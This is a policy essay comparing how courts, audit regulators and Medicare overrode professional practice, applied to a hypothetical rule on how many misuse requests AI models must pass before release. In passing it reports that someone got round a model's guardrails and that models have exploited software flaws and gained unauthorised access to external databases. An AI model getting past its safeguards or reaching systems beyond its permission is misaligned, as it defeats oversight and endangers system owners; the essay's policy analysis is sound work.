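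Landes and Posner could not see why an industry would fail to adopt a device worth much more to its customers than it cost. Hemel answers that perhaps nobody has found out that the device is worth that much. In Hemel's example, a radio costs 7 and is equally likely to cut a tug's expected losses of 10 by 9 or by 1. Its expected benefit is 5, so a sensible owner would not buy it. Finding out whether the reduction is 9 or 1 costs 2. Half the time, the owner would learn that the radio is worth buying and gain 2 by buying it, so the study would bring an average gain of 1, which is less than it costs. Three owners who shared the result would together gain 3 on average, which is more than the study costs, but each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it.

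Developers are in a similar position. A developer that finds out how many misuse requests are enough for a test pays the full cost of the research, and its competitors can copy the answer. This is a good reason for a government to fund the research, but not yet a reason to require 299 requests. Hemel points out that an industry that doesn't know how much care is enough can also take precautions that cost more than they are worth.

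#### Why courts defer to doctors

British courts mostly let doctors set their own standard. Under the *Bolam* test (1957), which Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat* (2023) calls the professional practice test, a doctor is not negligent in diagnosis or treatment if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors think it wrong. A judge without medical training has no good way to choose between two groups of competent specialists.

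The House of Lords qualified this rule in *Bolitho* (1997). A doctor had failed to attend a boy with breathing trouble, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have inserted a breathing tube. According to isurv's case summary, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the court held that a judge may reject a body of professional opinion if nobody can show that it is "reasonable or responsible". Timms Law's *Bolitho Test* explains that this means the opinion must have a logical basis. The defence still won. The trial judge had found the family's argument appealing as a layman but would not substitute a layman's view for the experts', and the Lords agreed.

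Under *Bolitho*, a regulator can ask whether relying on the 50 requests has a logical basis. If the requests were drawn at random and the model fails none of them, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The practice has a logical basis if the developer claims no more than that, but 50 requests are too few to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, however many competitors make the same claim.

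UK judges no longer defer to doctors about what to tell patients. Tan (2024), in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*, describes how the UK Supreme Court departed from *Bolam* on this point in *Montgomery* (2015). Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2023), the Supreme Court considered who decides which alternatives are reasonable. A man had died of a cardiac arrest, and relatives argued that the cardiologist should have discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with him. Both lower courts held that a doctor need not discuss a treatment the doctor considers unreasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports that view. The Supreme Court agreed.

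Evaluators can say what a test detects, but not what failure rate the public should accept. Medicine has a similar division, in which doctors decide which treatments are medically reasonable and patients decide which risks to take.

#### Helling v. Carey and what followed

The Washington State Supreme Court refused to defer to the profession even on diagnosis. Barbara Helling had been seeing the same eye doctors for years, mostly about contact lenses, when they first tested her for glaucoma in 1968. She was 32 and had already lost most of her field of vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. In *Helling v. Carey*, Justice Hunter (1974) held the doctors negligent anyway, because the pressure test was simple, inexpensive and harmless, and could have caught the disease before the damage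 became irreversible.

Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call the doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was really choosing who should bear the loss, which is close to liability without fault. A regulator can avoid this problem by raising a standard for the future without blaming anyone for meeting the old one.

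Washington's legislature responded with statutes that tied negligence to the care other practitioners take, but the courts read them narrowly. *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) was another glaucoma case. LexPlug's *Gates v. Jensen Case Brief* reports the court's holding that a doctor may be negligent for omitting a simple, risk-free test that the circumstances call for, even if the profession's customary standard is lower. The court kept reasonable prudence as the standard in *Harris v. Groth* (1983), according to a commentary by the legal database Casemine.

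The ruling's medical premise held up less well. Hunter had written that the test would detect glaucoma without doubt. But *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening* (1981) found that only about one in ten people with raised eye pressure has the disease, and that pressure tests are justified for screening only alongside tests of the visual field. If, for illustration, 1% of patients under 40 had raised pressure, testing 25,000 of them would send 250 for further examination to find one case. The court saw only the missed case, not the other 249 people who would have been sent for examination.

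Hunter's reasoning is strongest where the harm is grave and irreversible and the test is cheap, harmless and definitive. A test of 299 requests is cheap to run, and the misuse it guards against could do irreversible harm. But the test is not definitive, because it also stops good models.

### The American default

US federal agencies start from the opposite position to Hand's. Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires them to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", in the words of a notice from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB 1998). An agency that departs from such a standard must send its reasons to OMB through NIST, and OMB said it would send Congress a summary every year.

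OMB's instructions for applying the policy are in Circular A-119, which OMB (2016) revised for the first time since 1998. Under the circular, a standard is "impractical" if an agency could not use it at all, or if it would be ineffectual or would not serve the agency's programme. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the default saves agencies the cost of writing their own standards and lowers costs for suppliers.

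The Act favours standards developed through an open process and does not protect professional practice as such. Testing with 50 requests of the developer's own choosing is a habit, and no consensus standard yet sets a number. A federal agency could therefore adopt the example rule without displacing anything the Act covers, although it would still have to look for a suitable standard and record that it found none. If a standards body adopted 50 requests through an open process, the agency would have to explain why that number would not serve its purpose. Preferring a stricter test would be a weak explanation without evidence of what the 50 requests miss. The Act also gives no agency the power to impose a test, so that power has to come from another law.

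### The case for overriding practice

Much of the 2026 dispute over mandatory testing concerns the export control directive that the US government issued on 12 June against Anthropic's model Fable 5. The directive effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) writes that the order was not based on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way round the model's guardrails and alerted officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

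Sexton proposes a mandatory review of the most powerful models before release and a ban on any that fail. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants binding minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have the regulator set these standards by independent judgement "rather than averaging industry custom", which applies Hand's principle to regulation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also published blueprints for federal legislation.

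Posner's distinction between customers and strangers supports a mandate. Somebody who falls ill from a pathogen that a model helped to design may never have used the model, and so cannot punish its developer by cancelling a subscription. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), replies that developers have reputations to protect and lawsuits to fear. When Anthropic's own tests showed that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws throughout the digital economy, the company kept it from the public and gave a few firms access so they could strengthen their defences. No law required this restraint, but we cannot infer from it that a competitor with weaker tests or less to lose would do the same. Lawsuits also have a limit, since the victims of a large disaster cannot recover more than the developer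 and its insurers can pay.

Competition can keep testing lax even when every developer would prefer a stricter test. By the figures below, if only one developer tested with 299 requests, it would hold back about one good model in four, while rivals that kept to 50 would hold back one in twenty. ARI notes that developers can revise their safety commitments at will, and it proposes a federal minimum to stop them from weakening those commitments. A binding rule would put every developer it covers at the same disadvantage. It would not apply to a foreign developer that never enters the US market, which matters to Lyons because he sees a risk to America's lead in AI.

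A developer that writes the test, runs it and sells the model has a reason to choose easy requests. ARI accepts that developers have the deepest expertise and thinks they should contribute to standards but not write them. Outside auditors only partly solve the problem, because firms paid by the labs could become rubber stamps, as Sexton warns. Under ARI's plan, government examiners would do all the checking at first. If a healthy market in private verifiers emerged, the developer would eventually choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government would assign another.

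However, officials have interests of their own. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) expects an agency that can block models to punish companies that are out of political favour. Londoño reports that the government justified the Fable restrictions with verbal evidence and that Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get them lifted. Sexton, on the other side of the debate, concedes that future administrations could misuse such a power. Hidden test questions raise the same suspicion, because outsiders cannot check whether one company received harder questions than another.

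Developers hold most of the evidence about whether their tests work. They can see how often users get around their safeguards, while a regulator usually sees only what developers publish. Without developers' records, the regulator can hardly prove that professional practice falls short. But if it takes the lack of proof as a sign that practice is adequate, developers benefit from withholding evidence.

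Under the "trust but verify" approach of SB 53, California seeks that evidence from companies' own disclosures before overriding practice. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They call the law a critical first step and say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Under the same approach, developers subject to the example rule would have to report the results of their 50 requests, and perhaps run the hidden 299 without consequences, before anyone made the result binding. This suits risks that cause small incidents first, but the evidence would come too late if the first clear sign of weak safeguards were a mass-casualty attack.

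### The case against

Lyons's main objection is that officials know less than developers. Even developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), so Lyons argues that a government certificate of safety would at most give false comfort. This is a sound objection to certifying a model as safe, but the example rule would certify only a low failure rate on one defined set of requests. A government can also buy some of the missing expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year. In national security, officials may know more than developers about what attackers are trying to do.

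More money will not fix the immature science of AI measurement. Lyons cites an AEI colleague, Bronwyn Howell, to argue that AI is unlike medicine. A drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, but a language model responds to a nearly infinite range of inputs, and nobody can assign a probability to failures that nobody has imagined. Random sampling partly solves this problem. If testers draw 299 requests at random from a larger set, they can estimate the failure rate for that set. They learn nothing about the kinds of misuse that the set's writers did not think of, which a capable attacker will look for. Immature measurement is therefore a stronger objection to claiming that a model which passes is safe than to using a larger sample.

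Rules also become outdated. Sexton admits that new frontier models appear every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years or even decades to act. ARI proposes regular reviews, and its scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But ARI would also forbid the regulator to reduce the margin of safety from one review to the next. If requiring 299 requests turned out to block too many good models, the regulator might be unable to lower the number to 150. Setting a rule that can't be loosened later therefore requires better evidence at the start.

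Large companies may welcome regulation because it burdens smaller ones more. Lyons recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, and argues that established developers can absorb compliance costs that would keep a startup out of the market. ARI would cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. That spares most startups, though not an ambitious one about to catch up. Any developer can afford to send 299 requests. False holds, in which a test stops a model that should pass, are a heavier burden, and a company with one product can survive fewer of them than a company with ten. Incumbents would still have influence if the matter were left to professional practice, because the largest developers do most to shape it.

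Of the two critics, Lyons would let standards emerge from practitioners and from court cases about actual injuries, as they did for tugboats, while Londoño wants Congress to set clear parameters that apply only to significant risks. Londoño considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but thinks the current informal pressure may be worse, because a process set up by Congress would at least give public reasons and allow appeals. Sexton, who supports vetting, also complains that the current pressure is unpredictable. Publishing the sample size and pass mark would address that complaint, although hidden requests would leave some unpredictability.

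### What the example rule would gain and cost

Supporters of a mandate worry about false passes, while critics worry about false holds. These two kinds of error can be compared for the example rule.

Suppose that a bad model fails on 2% of misuse requests and a good one on 0.1%, that both tests draw requests at random from the same pool, and that a single failure stops the model. The chance of passing is then the chance of handling one request safely, raised to the power of the number of requests. For a bad model tested on 50 requests, this is 0.98^50, or 36%. The last two rows of the table also assume that one model in ten is bad, so 1,000 models include 100 bad ones and 900 good ones.

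| | 50 requests | 299 requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a bad model passes** | 36% | 0.2% |
| **Chance that a good model passes** | 95% | 74% |
| **False passes per 1,000 models** | 36 | 0.2 |
| **False holds per 1,000 models** | 44 | 233 |

The longer test prevents about 36 false passes and causes about 189 extra false holds, or about 5.2 false holds for each false pass prevented. Leaving aside the expense of testing, the longer test is worthwhile only when a false pass does more than about five times as much harm as a false hold.

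Even when the harm in question is a biological attack, that ratio may be hard to reach, because most false passes will not lead to one. Suppose, for illustration, that one false pass in a hundred causes a loss of $1 billion, about SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, and the rest cause none. The average false pass then costs $10 million, and the longer test is worthwhile only if a false hold costs less than about $1.9 million. Delaying a leading model by a month could easily cost more. If half of all false passes caused a $1 billion loss, that limit would rise to about $96 million.

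The developer bears most of the loss from a false hold, through lost sales, but strangers may bear most of the harm from a false pass. A competent developer with good statistics that considers only its own losses could therefore choose 50 requests even if a false pass did society twenty times as much harm as a false hold. This example puts numbers on Posner's point about strangers, and it is the best reason to think that practice falls short here.

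The break-even figure is fragile, however. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even cost of a false pass, in false holds |
|---|---|
| **None** | 5.2 |
| **Half of all models are bad** | 0.6 |
| **One model in 20 is bad** | 11 |
| **One model in 100 is bad** | 57 |
| **Bad models fail on 1% of requests** | 3.4 |
| **Bad models fail on 5% of requests** | 25 |
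| **Good models fail on 0.01% of requests** | 0.6 |
| **Good models fail on 0.5% of requests** | 14 |
| **Graders mark one safe answer in 500 as a failure** | 12 |
| **Developers get three tries, with fresh requests each time** | 0.2 |

The longer test helps least when bad models are rare or fail often. A model that fails on 5% of requests has only an 8% chance of passing the 50-request test, so adding 249 requests would catch few more models like it. Grading errors also matter a great deal, because a longer test gives graders more chances to reject a good model by mistake.

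Allowing retakes changes the result most. With up to three tries under either rule, the bad model passes the short test 74% of the time but the long one less than 1% of the time, while a good model passes the long test 98% of the time. The figure of 0.2 doesn't count delays between attempts, and the government would need up to 897 requests for each model. Even so, it suggests that much of the loss under the example rule comes from stopping a model after one failed attempt, not from requiring 299 requests.

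All these figures concern the size of the test, since both versions draw from the same pool, and using a hidden set is a separate change. If a developer chose requests so easy that the bad model failed on only 0.5% of them, that model would pass the 50-request test 78% of the time. With everything else unchanged, the break-even figure would fall from 5.2 to about 2.4. The government set can also have faults. If its 299 requests were reworded versions of 30 ideas, they might reveal little more than 30 requests would.

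The share of bad models is the hardest figure to estimate. Too few models reach the frontier each year for a regulator to tell by counting whether one in ten is bad or one in a hundred, and the break-even figure differs elevenfold between those two cases. A trial run of the hidden test on existing models would help more in estimating the other unknowns, such as how often good models fail and how often graders make mistakes.

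### Questions an official should be able to answer

- What do competent developers do now, and when did anyone last check?
- What failure rate can the current test rule out, and do developers claim more than that?
- Who would suffer from a false pass, and could they have protected themselves through a contract or a lawsuit?
- Does any competent developer already use the stricter test, and what did it find?
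- If a consensus standard exists, why would it not do the job?
- How many false holds is it worth accepting to prevent one false pass, and does the rule still pay if the share of bad models is half the estimate?
- Could a duty to disclose results, or a trial without penalties, supply the missing evidence before serious harm occurs?

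## What happened when governments overrode auditors and doctors

The US government took over auditing standards from the auditing profession in 2003. Medicare, the federal health insurer for older people, has since told hospitals how quickly to treat pneumonia and sepsis. Researchers have measured what followed in each case, so these episodes are better evidence about overriding a profession than a court's judgment on one sunken barge or missed diagnosis.

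### How auditors lost control of their standards

An auditor examines a company's accounts and tells investors whether they can rely on them. The company pays the auditor, so an auditor who objects too often may lose the client. Until 2002 the profession policed itself. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote the standards, and audit firms reviewed one another's work. Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon afterwards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write standards for audits of listed companies, inspect audit firms and discipline them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, approves the board's standards and budget.

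In April 2003 the board adopted the AICPA's existing standards as its first, on an interim basis, as the Act allowed. It had barely begun to hire staff, and the auditors of thousands of companies needed standards to work from. Enron had also given Congress more reason to distrust how auditors applied their standards than to think every standard was wrong. Many of the interim standards were still in force twenty years later, so for much of an ordinary audit the government changed only who enforced the profession's standards. An AI regulator could begin the same way, by making the 50-request test compulsory and checking that developers run it properly, before deciding whether to require 299 requests.

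The first major standard the board wrote itself went badly. The Act required auditors to report on a company's internal controls, which are the routines that prevent errors and fraud, such as having a second person approve large payments. Auditing Standard 2, adopted in 2004, gave detailed instructions for doing this. Auditors had to test the controls themselves, judge how well managers had assessed them, and follow transactions through every major process each year. They also had a strong reason to test too much, because a new inspector was checking their work.

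In 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, surveyed 217 mostly large companies and put their average first-year cost at $4.36 million. The SEC had forecast about $91,000 per company. That was far too low, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. The forecast left out auditors' fees and covered many smaller companies, and the finance directors had an interest in reporting high costs.

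Auditing Standard 5 replaced Auditing Standard 2 in 2007. It required auditors to start from the parts of the accounts where a serious error was most likely, and then test the controls that mattered there. It also dropped the separate opinion on managers' own assessment and let auditors rely more on other people's work. An SEC survey in 2009 found that average costs had fallen by about 19%, though some of the saving probably came from companies and auditors becoming more practised. The SEC had meanwhile kept postponing the auditor's report for the smallest listed companies, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. The duty stayed in the statute throughout, but Congress had left the method to the board, so the board could correct it in three years without a new Act.

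### Did inspection improve audits?

The evidence for the board's inspections is better than the evidence for its standards. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments, including China's, refused to let American inspectors visit audit firms on their territory. Auditors open to inspection became more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. But countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refuse them.

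*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) estimated the effect of inspecting auditors by using differences in when each auditor's inspections began. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections had begun, so investors evidently trusted the figures more. The study measures only that trust, which could have been misplaced.

Some of the improvement came from weaker firms leaving. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these firms had generally done poorer work than those that stayed.

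In the early years the inspectors mostly enforced standards that the profession had written. These studies therefore support outside checking, but they provide little evidence on whether a government writes better tests than practitioners do. For the invented example rule, they are a reason to have someone other than the developer run the requests, but they do not help in choosing between 50 and 299.

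#### What the latest inspection figures mean

The board's own figures look like strong evidence of progress. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. In 2025 inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the results by type of firm.

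| Audit firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **All inspected firms** | 38% | 23% |
| **Big Four US firms** | 20% | 8% |
| **Six US firms in global networks (including the Big Four)** | 26% | 13% |
| **Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients** | 52% | 18% |
| **Other US firms with 100 or fewer** | 53% | 32% |
| **Non-US firms in global networks** | 24% | 26% |
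| **Other non-US firms** | 76% | 58% |

A longer series makes the progress less clear. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the Big Four's rate as 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. It is hard to believe that the firms' carefulness changed enough to explain both the doubling in two years and the fall to about a third over the next two. An article reposted by caalley, an Indian accountancy site, reports that the firms privately attribute the rise to inspectors having started to count minor errors they would once have let pass.

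There is also reason to be suspicious of the fall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that if the trend since 2022 had continued, the Big Four's rate for 2025 would have been about 17%. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%, and the article puts the odds of the last drop happening by chance at one in 6,000. The drop may reflect a change in the inspector rather than in the audits. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private before the board publishes them. The article acknowledges that the suspicion of leniency is speculative, and the law keeps secret most of the records that would settle it.

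Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, as Flook explains in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026), so the rates do not describe a firm's audits in general. A deficient audit also does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a paper from the industry's own policy group, the Center for Audit Quality, counts one restatement of accounts among 312 audits reviewed in 2025. That may mean that most deficiencies are harmless, or that some errors have not surfaced yet.

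A hidden AI test would have the same weakness. If the share of models passing it rose from 60% to 90%, outsiders could not tell whether the models had improved or the government had chosen easier requests. The agency could guard against this by running each new set of requests on the same few older models and publishing their scores.

The board is now moving back towards the profession in several ways. The SEC (2026) cut the board's budget for the year by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, which could let them examine more audits. The board has also delayed QC 1000, a new standard on firms' quality control. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open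 Meeting* (2026) reports that Logothetis told staff to ask the public which of the standard's requirements are unnecessary and to bring it closer to the international standard where appropriate. But in November 2026 the PCAOB also proposed a permanent inspection programme for audits of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers.

### Antibiotics within four hours

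Medicare's rules for hospitals constrained professional judgement more than most auditing standards do. In the early 2000s the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began measuring how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arriving at hospital, and it published each hospital's score.

The target had some evidence behind it. *Timing of Antibiotic Administration and Outcomes for Medicare Patients Hospitalized With Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Houck et al., 2004) studied 13,771 older patients who had not taken antibiotics before they arrived. Of those treated within four hours, 11.6% died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. But the researchers did not assign patients to early or late treatment. Doctors may have taken longer to treat patients with confusing symptoms, and those patients may have been more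 likely to die anyway.

The clock started when the patient arrived, before anybody knew what was wrong. A doctor who waited for an X-ray might miss the target, while one who gave antibiotics to everyone with a cough and a fever would meet it. The score did not drop when some of those patients turned out to have something else.

*Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar et al., 2007) reviewed the records of 518 patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in 2003 or 2005, before and after the four-hour target took hold. The share treated within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, and the share whose final diagnosis was not pneumonia rose from 24% to 41%. Deaths did not change significantly.

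*Antibiotic Timing and Errors in Diagnosing Pneumonia* (Welker and colleagues, 2008) made a similar comparison of 548 patients. It found that the odds that a patient admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia met the criteria for it were 39% lower after the target for the first antibiotic dose dropped from eight hours to four. The average time to the first dose hardly changed. Both studies are small and neither had a comparison group, so something else could have affected diagnosis in those years. But their results agree with each other and with what one would expect of doctors working to a four-hour deadline.

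CMS relaxed the limit to six hours in the late 2000s and retired the measure in the early 2010s. Prompt treatment was a reasonable aim, but the agency scored only patients who had pneumonia, so it had no measure that would worsen when doctors treated people without it. The example rule has the same gap because it includes no harmless requests.

### One sepsis bundle for every hospital

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within hours, and its early signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In October 2015 CMS began requiring hospitals to report how often they followed a set of steps called the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management Bundle, or SEP-1.

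Within three hours, clinicians must measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate must also get 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. Within six hours, clinicians must repeat the lactate test if the first result was high. For patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, they must also record a second examination and, if blood pressure stays low, give drugs to raise it.

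The Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) supported the focus on sepsis but objected to SEP-1. Many patients who seem to have sepsis do not, and the measure pushed doctors to give all of them powerful antibiotics even when the diagnosis was uncertain. Overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. The society also thought the definition of "time zero", when the clock starts, was too complicated for reviewers to apply consistently. It proposed limiting the measure to septic shock (Winslow, 2020, *IDSA Sepsis Committee and SEP-1 Quality Measures*).

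CMS scores the bundle as all or nothing, so a hospital that misses one step fails for that patient. Suppose a patient in septic shock needs seven steps, and a hospital completes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete all seven for only 48% of such patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* gives a similar figure, about 49%, for average national compliance. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a competent hospital can get a poor score. Under the example rule, the chances of passing each of the 299 requests multiply in the same way.

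#### The effect on deaths

Two studies looked for an effect on mortality and found none. *Treatment Patterns and Clinical Outcomes After the Introduction of the Medicare Sepsis Performance Measure* (Barbash, Davis and colleagues, 2021) covered 54,225 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017 at 11 hospitals in one health system. Two years after the measure, SEP-1, began, the share of patients who had a lactate test within three hours was 23.7 percentage points higher than expected without the measure. The share who received prompt antibiotics was only 4.7 points higher, and the share who received adequate fluids was 3.4 points higher. The estimated change in mortality was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about one point.

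In *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied a more varied group of 114 hospitals and 117,510 patients. They identified suspected sepsis from test results and vital signs instead of diagnosis codes. Diagnosis codes can mislead because a campaign against sepsis leads doctors to recognise milder cases, and counting those cases lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves. Lactate testing rose from 55% of patients in late 2013 to 77% in late 2017. The share of patients who died in hospital or left for hospice care was 20.3% before SEP-1 and 20.4% after it.

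A regulator who counted only deaths in hospital could easily have reached the opposite conclusion from the same data, because those deaths fell from 14.0% to 13.2%. But discharges to hospice rose from 6.3% to 7.2% over the same period, so more patients were dying somewhere else.

Neither study had a control group, because SEP-1 applied to the whole country at once. Rhee and colleagues could not measure fluids. Their data also ended before CMS published hospitals' scores in July 2018, so their study would have missed any effect of public embarrassment. Both studies assess the reporting rule and do not establish whether the bundle helps a patient who receives it.

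Supporters of SEP-1 could point to other research in which patients who got the full bundle died less often. Rhee, Train and colleagues tested that argument in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (2025) by reading the medical records of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Of the 335 whose care complied, 11.9% died in hospital, against 16.1% of the other 255. But the second group had more patients who were older, had several other illnesses, were confused or had no fever. These patients are harder to diagnose and more likely to die.

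The researchers adjusted for these differences in stages. Before adjustment, the odds of death with compliant care were 0.60 times the odds without it. This figure rose to 0.71 after adjusting for age and other illnesses, to 0.86 after adding the severity of the sepsis, and to 1.08, which indicates no benefit, after adding the complications found in the records. Because there were only 81 deaths, the final estimate could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.91. The study therefore cannot rule out a real benefit or harm, but it does show that the original comparison was unreliable.

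The same mistake is easy to make in AI evaluation. If models that pass the 299 requests later cause fewer incidents, the reason may be that careful developers both pass tests and run their services well, not that the test prevented any incidents.

By 2023 CMS was planning to tie hospitals' payments to their SEP-1 scores, not just to whether they reported them. Six medical societies objected in *Improving Sepsis Outcomes in the Era of Pay-for-Performance and Electronic Quality Measures* (2023), which recommended retiring SEP-1 and measuring patient outcomes instead, such as deaths within 30 days. CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are now developing measures of outcomes and of hospitals' sepsis programmes, according to Guideline Central's *Hospital Strategies to Improve Sepsis Outcomes* (2026).

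### New York's sepsis regulations

New York had acted two years before SEP-1. In May 2013 it issued Rory's Regulations, named after a 12-year-old boy who had died of sepsis. Every acute hospital had to write its own protocol for recognising and treating sepsis, train its staff to use it, and report to the state how often it followed the protocol and what happened to the patients. But the state required every protocol to provide for antibiotics within three hours and, for patients with signs of poor circulation, fluids within six.

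Kahn, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis*, compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which did not mandate sepsis protocols at the time. The study covered 1,012,410 admissions to 509 hospitals between 2011 and September 2015. In New York, the share of sepsis patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 26.3% to 22.0%. In the other four states it fell from 22.0% to 19.1%.

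On those raw figures, New York improved by 1.4 points more than its neighbours. Kahn and colleagues' estimate is larger. By the last quarter of their study, mortality in New York was 3.2 points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4). The difference is partly because New York had been improving more slowly than the other states before 2013, and their model assumes that this would have continued. When they compared New York only with states that had similar earlier trends, the estimate was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

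They also looked for side effects. Infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a common consequence of heavy antibiotic use, fell relative to the other states. Use of central venous catheters, tubes placed in a large vein, rose by 4.8 points relative to those states, mainly because hospitals there were giving up the catheters faster. A large trial published at about that time had suggested that the intensive monitoring they are used for brought little benefit. New York's rules may therefore have kept an outdated practice going, even though each hospital wrote its own protocol.

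Rhee and colleagues were not fully convinced by the fall in deaths. Hospitals in New York reported many more sepsis cases after the regulations, so milder cases could account for some of the fall, and counts of hospital deaths leave out patients who go home or to a hospice to die. Kahn and colleagues had found no significant change in how hospitals coded sepsis, but they had no data on deaths after discharge. They also warned that New York started with worse results than its neighbours, so a state with good sepsis care might gain little from the same rules.

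The state programme's own figures show that mortality fell from 28.8% to 24.4% over 27 months among 91,357 patients, according to *Decoding Sepsis*. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

### What the better rules had in common

The evidence suggests that trust in hospitals explains why New York succeeded and SEP-1 failed, but it does not prove it. New York also required training and reported outcomes, and the studies of the two policies counted deaths differently. A fair comparison would need to use the same method for both.

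Both policies relied on much the same research in favour of early treatment, so the strength of the medical evidence does not distinguish them either. It does help to explain the pneumonia measure. A difference of about one percentage point in an observational study was enough reason to encourage prompt treatment, but weak grounds for a deadline that applied to patients with no diagnosis.

The room a rule left for judgement is a better guide to how well it worked. Auditing Standard 5 let auditors decide where the serious risks lay, and New York let each hospital fit the protocol to its own staff and wards. The four-hour target and SEP-1 fixed the steps or the timing for patients who differed a great deal. Under both, practitioners did more of whatever was easiest to count. Lactate testing rose quickly because a hospital can add the test to a standard order form, while the use of fluids and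 antibiotics, which requires a decision about the particular patient, hardly changed.

Medicare introduced SEP-1 nationally, so researchers had no hospitals outside the programme for comparison. New York had something closer to a pilot, because some New York City hospitals had already joined a voluntary sepsis programme. Kahn and colleagues got similar results when they excluded those hospitals, so the regulations seem to have worked even in hospitals without that experience. The SEC's repeated delays for small companies were useful in a similar way, because the companies least able to afford Auditing Standard 2 were not subject to it until its cost was known.

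The cases differed most in how quickly regulators corrected their rules. The audit board replaced its standard after three years. IDSA asked CMS to narrow SEP-1 in 2020, but in 2025 the agency was still moving towards paying hospitals based on their SEP-1 scores. One difference is that within a year thousands of companies could put a dollar figure on what Auditing Standard 2 cost them, while unnecessary antibiotics do most of their harm later, to patients who will never connect it with a reporting rule.

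### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

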